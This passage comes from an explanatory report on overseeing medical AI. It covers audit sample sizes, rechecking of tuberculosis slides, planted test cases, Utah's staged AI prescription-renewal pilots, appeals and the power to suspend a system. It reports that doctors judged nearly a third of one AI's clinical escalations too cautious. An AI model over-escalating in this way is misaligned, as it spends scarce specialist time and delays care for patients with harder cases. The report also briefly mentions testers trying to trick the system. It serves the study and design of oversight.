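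An audit that finds no errors is also useful. If 59 randomly chosen readings contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would nearly always have produced at least one. As a rule of thumb, if n random cases contain no errors, an error rate above 3/n is unlikely.

Measuring the error rate takes longer than finding an error. In the clinic, 59 readings would contain about three errors, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. After three months of daily readings, or about 780 images, the range would narrow to roughly 3.5% to 6.5%.

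The clinic can also use the weekly count as an alarm, for example by investigating whenever 60 readings contain seven or more errors. At the usual error rate of 5%, the alarm would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rate doubled to 10%, it would go off in 39% of weeks, and the clinic would have an 86% chance of noticing within four weeks. In those four weeks, the software would have produced about 400 wrong results.

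These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches 80% of them would need 74 cases instead of 59. The auditor should also read each image before seeing the software's answer, or automation bias will make the software look better than it is.

A clinic with nobody who can read an X-ray can check the software with laboratory tests instead. The software clears 178 patients a day, four of whom have tuberculosis. If a nurse collected sputum from 132 cleared patients chosen at random, the samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. At $20 each, the tests would cost $2,640.

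Researchers have already audited AI in this way. Specialists regraded a sample of the eye photographs that Google's software had read in India, and 108 doctors read a random sample of notes from Penda Health. Both audits measured the quality of care, but neither tested whether regular auditing makes care safer.

### What a random sample misses

An audit doesn't help most of the patients who got a wrong result. The clinic's software makes 50 errors in a five-day week, and 60 careful readings find about three of them. The clinic can call those patients back, but not the other 47 or so.

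A small audit will also miss most rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the clinician would have to read almost 30,000 images, which would take about 2,500 hours. Finding no errors in 59 cases therefore provides very little evidence that a rare, potentially fatal error is absent.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in a small group, such as the older minority women in the earlier example, whose tuberculosis the software mostly misses. If the clinic sees one such patient a month, a daily sample of 12 images out of 200 has only about a 50% chance of including any of them in a year, and a single missed case would look like bad luck. The clinic could read every image from that group, but it would only know to do so if someone already suspected a problem.

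### Rechecking tuberculosis slides

Tuberculosis programmes in poor countries have for many years used sampling audits to check the work of people rather than software. A technician smears a patient's sputum on a glass slide, stains it and looks for the bacteria under a microscope. Experts can't re-examine every slide, so they recheck a sample from each laboratory.

*Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* describes the procedure in Uganda, which aims to recheck 40 slides per laboratory each year:

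1. Every quarter, a district supervisor picks ten slides from the laboratory's register, the first at random and the rest at a fixed interval. Picking from the register and not from the slide box makes it harder for a laboratory to leave out a doubtful slide.
2. The supervisor gives the slides to a controller in the district, with identification numbers but without the laboratory's results.
3. The controller re-examines them with the same technique that the laboratory used.

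If the two readings differ, someone has to decide which is right. In *The Quality of Sputum Smear Microscopy*, a study of laboratories in Ethiopia's West Amhara region, a second controller decided.

Many programmes use lot quality assurance sampling to decide how many slides to check. The method comes from factories, where inspectors accept or reject a whole batch from a small sample. In Tajikistan, according to *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories*, the national coordinator calculates a sample size for each laboratory every year. The standard is 80% sensitivity relative to the controllers, and the sample may contain no errors.

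Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 slides a year, and a controller would call 100 of them positive. If the laboratory's relative sensitivity is 80%, it misses 20 of those positives, or 2% of all its slides. By the audit formula, a controller would need to recheck 149 random slides for a 95% chance of finding a miss. A flat quota of 40 slides would give a 55% chance, so this laboratory would pass almost half the time. But a laboratory that misses only one positive slide in its 1,000 would also fail the 149-slide check about 14% of the time. A failed check should therefore lead to a visit before any penalty.

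Flat quotas are popular because they are simple. A malaria programme in Pakistan chose one for that reason, according to *District level external quality assurance (EQA) of malaria microscopy in Pakistan*. The older method was to recheck every positive slide and 5% to 10% of the negative ones. For a laboratory with 10,000 slides a year, a tenth of them positive, that meant rechecking 1,450 to 1,900 slides.

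The rechecks do find mistakes. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* reports that controllers disagreed with nine of 283 results from private laboratories in Addis Ababa. Seven of the nine were positive slides that the laboratories had called negative. The laboratories had therefore missed seven of the 45 slides that the controllers read as positive, so the overall agreement rate of 97% made them look better at finding tuberculosis than they were.

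An audit can easily fail for practical reasons. In the same study, 19 of the 33 laboratories had kept no slides, so nobody could recheck their work. *External quality assessment for acid fast bacilli smear microscopy* (Ayana, Kidanemariam and colleagues, 2015) rechecked 578 slides from eight institutions in eastern Ethiopia and found shortages of materials and poor storage during site visits.

Shortages of money and staff were the other obstacles. Ugandan supervisors sometimes missed visits because they lacked resources, and collected extra slides the next time. Tajikistan's scheme has depended on donors since 2007. Districts in Pakistan didn't have enough levels of laboratory staff, so the programme involved doctors from the health facilities. Ethiopia opened microscopy centres faster than it could check them, and until shortly before 2016 only a few regional laboratories did any rechecking,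 according to Melese, Jerene and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking*.

AI removes some of these obstacles. Software can store every image, draw the sample and send it to a reader in another city, so nobody has to drive a box of slides across a district. A clinic must still make sure that the system keeps the images, find a reader, and find someone to keep paying for the audits after the launch budget runs out.

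### Planted test cases

A sampling audit measures the software. A clinic can measure the reviewer by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Airports test baggage screeners with a technique called threat image projection. The system inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require the technique. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that officials also use it to monitor individual screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

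Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also make people more attentive. They asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, only 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, with hardly any extra false alarms. Showing the extra pictures in one block or scattering them among the others made no clear difference.

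Later experiments suggested that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The planted cases helped mainly with targets that resembled them. A clinic that planted only large, obvious tumours would therefore probably not help its reviewer notice the faint shadows of early tuberculosis.

The same paper lists remedies that earlier researchers had tried with little success. For example, people who were made to wait before answering still tended to miss rare targets. Reviewers need enough time, but a legal minimum time per case wouldn't guarantee that they spend it looking at the image.

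All these participants were students looking for letters. Airport practice is closer to the clinic's situation, but *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that the inserted images sometimes look unrealistic. If a strange edge makes a false gun easy to spot, the screener's score will be too high.

In the clinic, the supplier could plant two results a day, each pairing an X-ray from a patient with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis with a false "clear" verdict. The clinician would see 100 of them in ten weeks. If the clinician caught 40, the clinic could estimate that the clinician corrects about 40% of such misses, give or take ten percentage points. That share is part of d, a quantity in the residual-error formula that the clinic can't estimate from its ordinary records. At 18 seconds each, the two extra cases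 would take 36 seconds a day. Planting cases at the rate Becker and colleagues used would mean 40 a day, which would take 12 minutes of the clinician's hour.

The system must reveal and delete each planted case immediately, or someone may order treatment for a fictitious patient. If a clinician misses six in ten planted errors while spending 18 seconds on each image, the clinic should reduce the number of images before sending anyone for training, because the low score may reflect a lack of time. Planted cases can test only for errors that someone has already thought of.

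### Trying the software out before anyone relies on it

Before launch, a clinic can try silent running, in which the software reads real patients' images in the background while staff work as usual. This quickly exposes problems that anyone can measure, such as a slow connection, an unexpectedly high number of flagged patients or many unreadable images.

Measuring accuracy takes more work because the clinic needs to know the right answers. For tuberculosis, silent running could also serve as the local calibration study that WHO describes. Clinics could share one study if they use the same kind of X-ray machine and see similar patients.

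Silent running is ethically problematic because the software may flag a danger without staff seeing the warning, as happened before one of the deaths at Penda Health. A clinic could avoid this by having someone check the most alarming results the same day, although this would slightly weaken the comparison.

Background tests also can't show how staff will respond to the results. At Penda, a silent trial might have revealed that alerts arrived late, but not how often officers would ignore them.

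### Utah's staged release

The people who run a new system can review every case at first and relax the review as good results accumulate. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

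In the first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI.

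The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025. The last column of the table assumes each review takes five minutes, as in the clinic.

| Stage | What doctors review | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 21 hours |
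| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 83 hours |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | 4 to 8 hours per 1,000 renewals |

The full human check is feasible because it is temporary. The clinic could copy the first stage by starting with 12 patients a day and would finish it in 21 working days. Even the lightest stage would be difficult at full volume, since checking 5% of 200 daily results means ten careful readings, which would take 50 minutes a day.

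If none of 250 cases contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 1.2%. However, an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 250, and a 71% chance among the first 1,250.

The average could also hide poor results for a dangerous drug. If most early patients took a common blood pressure pill, 250 good renewals would be little evidence that renewals of blood thinners are safe. Utah has since changed this rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

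The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce did set them for a later pilot by Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that doctors would disagree with 4% of the time in the long run has about a 3% chance of passing the first test. At a true disagreement rate of 1%, the chance is about 89%.

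### Early results from Utah

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from Doctronic's first five months, when doctors still reviewed every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. When the AI passed a case to a doctor for a clinical reason, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

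The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the second doctor reviewed renewals that the first had not approved and so could only raise the score. Nobody seems to have rechecked the 91% that the first doctor approved, which would include any renewals a hurried reviewer approved by mistake. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% standard, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

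The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the state's medical board, the office said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that their disagreements generally involved mild risks, and that an independent evaluation had begun. Agreement between doctors is a reasonable benchmark for routine renewals, but it doesn't show that the patients did well.

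About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the pilot's protections made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The American College of Physicians objects to the plan to relax the reviews. It argues that renewals are often more complicated than they seem, because a request for more pills can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The AI asks about symptoms and recent health, but a patient may not know which changes matter. Doctors reviewing a random sample would find this problem only if they looked beyond the AI's own record of the conversation.

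More seriously, the agreement does not specify an error rate at which doctors must go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic may also update its AI after the first 1,250 patients, whose results would then describe an older system. A cautious regulator would repeat at least part of the first stage after any major update.

Utah is expanding the approach despite the thin evidence. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Their subjects include acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

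### Following up patients and reporting incidents

A clinic can also track what happens to patients after the AI's result. Its staff clear about 890 patients a week, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. A nurse who phoned 100 of the 890 a month later, at three minutes a call, would spend five hours and reach about two of the missed patients, who might still be coughing. Comparing the clinic's list with the district's register of new tuberculosis cases would take less time, but it would find only people already diagnosed elsewhere.

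Patient outcomes matter more than agreement between readers, but modest changes in outcomes are hard to detect. Even the Penda trial was too small to show whether patients benefited, so a single clinic might notice a disaster but miss a moderate rise in harm.

Incident reporting requires almost no resources until something goes wrong. Doctronic must tell Utah about every complaint and every adverse health outcome it learns of that results from a renewal. Patients can also complain directly to the state. One alert pharmacist could report a one-in-10,000 error that a sampling audit would almost certainly miss.

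However, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. If the clinic gets no complaints about 4,000 results, the software may have made no mistakes, or it may have made 200 that nobody noticed. Auditing 59 random results and finding no errors would give the clinic better evidence about the rest. Utah had received no reports of serious incidents after three months, which is also weak evidence, although the doctors who reviewed every renewal there could have noticed some problems.

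### Few appeals, many reversals

Appeals rely on the people affected to find errors. The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover 33 million people on Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. These insurers often require approval before treatment, and some use AI to review the requests.

Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

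People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged denials were probably wrong less often than the appealed ones. But if one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. The figures also don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. Appeals succeed less often in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Only 28.7% of appeals against denials of this kind succeeded there in 2022.

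The rates also differ widely between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health, while the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A regulator could use a high success rate as a reason to investigate, but it can't learn from appeals how many unchallenged denials were wrong. It would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of those denials. With 300 files, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about six percentage points.

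Appeals can also take months, as Nick van Terheyden's did against Cigna, and patients whom the clinic's software has wrongly cleared have no reason to appeal. Appeals work best as a backup for denials and false alarms, and only if the person hearing them has enough time and is free to reverse the decision.

### Specialists in another city

A remote specialist can supply the knowledge that a rural clinic lacks. A radiologist could carefully read 96 images in an eight-hour day, or 12 from each of eight clinics. The clinics would choose them by deferral, sending the images that were hardest for the software. This lets a district share an expert whom no single clinic could hire, although it doesn't reduce the total amount of expert work.

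Software that escalates too many cases can waste this expert time. In Utah, doctors thought nearly a third of the AI's clinical escalations were unnecessary. If the clinic's software sent the radiologist 12 images a day and a third were easy, four patients with harder images might not get a proper reading.

If a remote specialist's reading is slow, fewer patients may act on it, as in the Rwandan eye trial. The specialist also can't see a dialysis catheter that the notes don't mention. The clinic therefore needs a fast connection, a deadline for each reading and a nurse who can describe the patient. Otherwise, the specialist may become another reviewer who approves cases without properly checking them.

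### The power to stop

These checks protect later patients only if someone acts on the results. In Utah, the office can end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason. It can also restrict the system without stopping it, and has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs the AI may renew.

The state's medical board has no such power. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

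The refusal was defensible while a doctor reviewed every renewal, but that defense will not apply once doctors review only a sample. The dispute also shows that authority and expertise can belong to different bodies. The office could stop the pilot but relied at first on figures from the company's own doctors. The board had the medical expertise, but all it could do was write a letter.

A stopping rule is more credible if people agree on it before launch. The clinic could decide that seven errors in 60 audited images will trigger an investigation and ten will stop the software. It should also name the person who must act and protect that person from reprisals, as the EDPS checklist recommends for staff who halt a system.

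Stopping the software is hard where few people can take over its work. Without it, the clinic's hour of careful reading covers 12 patients, and the other 188 need a different plan, such as sputum tests for the sickest. If the clinic discovers a fault after four weeks, rereading the roughly 4,000 earlier results would take 333 hours. A clinic without a fallback will be tempted to keep using faulty software. That may be reasonable, because faulty software may still find more tuberculosis than no reading at all.

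### Who still has to do the work

The table grades the evidence for each safeguard. "Tested with AI" means that someone has measured the safeguard's results with an AI system, and "borrowed" means that the main evidence comes from another field. "Proposed" includes rules that a regulator has adopted but nobody has evaluated. The last column shows which of Duke Health's four conditions for meaningful oversight is most likely to be missing.

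| Safeguard | Evidence | Staff time in the invented clinic | Condition still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling audit | Tested with AI as a measurement, borrowed as a routine | 5 hours for 59 images | Knowledge, from a reader or a laboratory test |
| Planted test cases | Borrowed from airports | 36 seconds a day for two cases | Time to look properly |
| Local validation | Tested with AI | Sputum tests for 1,380 patients | Knowledge of the right answers |
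| Silent running | Tested with AI in research | Little, unless it measures accuracy | Ability to intervene for a patient in danger |
| Staged release | Tested with AI, early results only | 21 hours for the first 250 patients | Time at launch |
| Outcome monitoring | Tested with AI in trials | 5 hours for 100 phone calls | Ability to trace and treat patients |
| Incident reporting | Proposed, and required in Utah | A few minutes per report | Knowledge to recognise an error |
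| Appeals | Borrowed from health insurance | 25 minutes a day for five appeals | Authority to reverse a decision |
| Remote specialist | Tested with AI in part | 5 minutes per image, elsewhere | Ability to act before the patient leaves |
| Suspension | Proposed, and available in Utah | One meeting, then the fallback | Authority to stop |

Duke Health's summary also recommends building oversight into every stage from purchase to retirement, so that it doesn't depend on one person's vigilance. A supplier or a health ministry could handle the planted cases, the validation study and the incident analysis, so that this work doesn't take up the clinician's time.

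But the central body also needs staff to read what companies submit. Utah requires companies that use generative AI to submit the test cases they used to try to break their own systems (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*), and then to report every month. Utah's AI policy office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals. A regulator that approved proposals faster than it could audit them would be in the same position as the clinician with 18 seconds per image.
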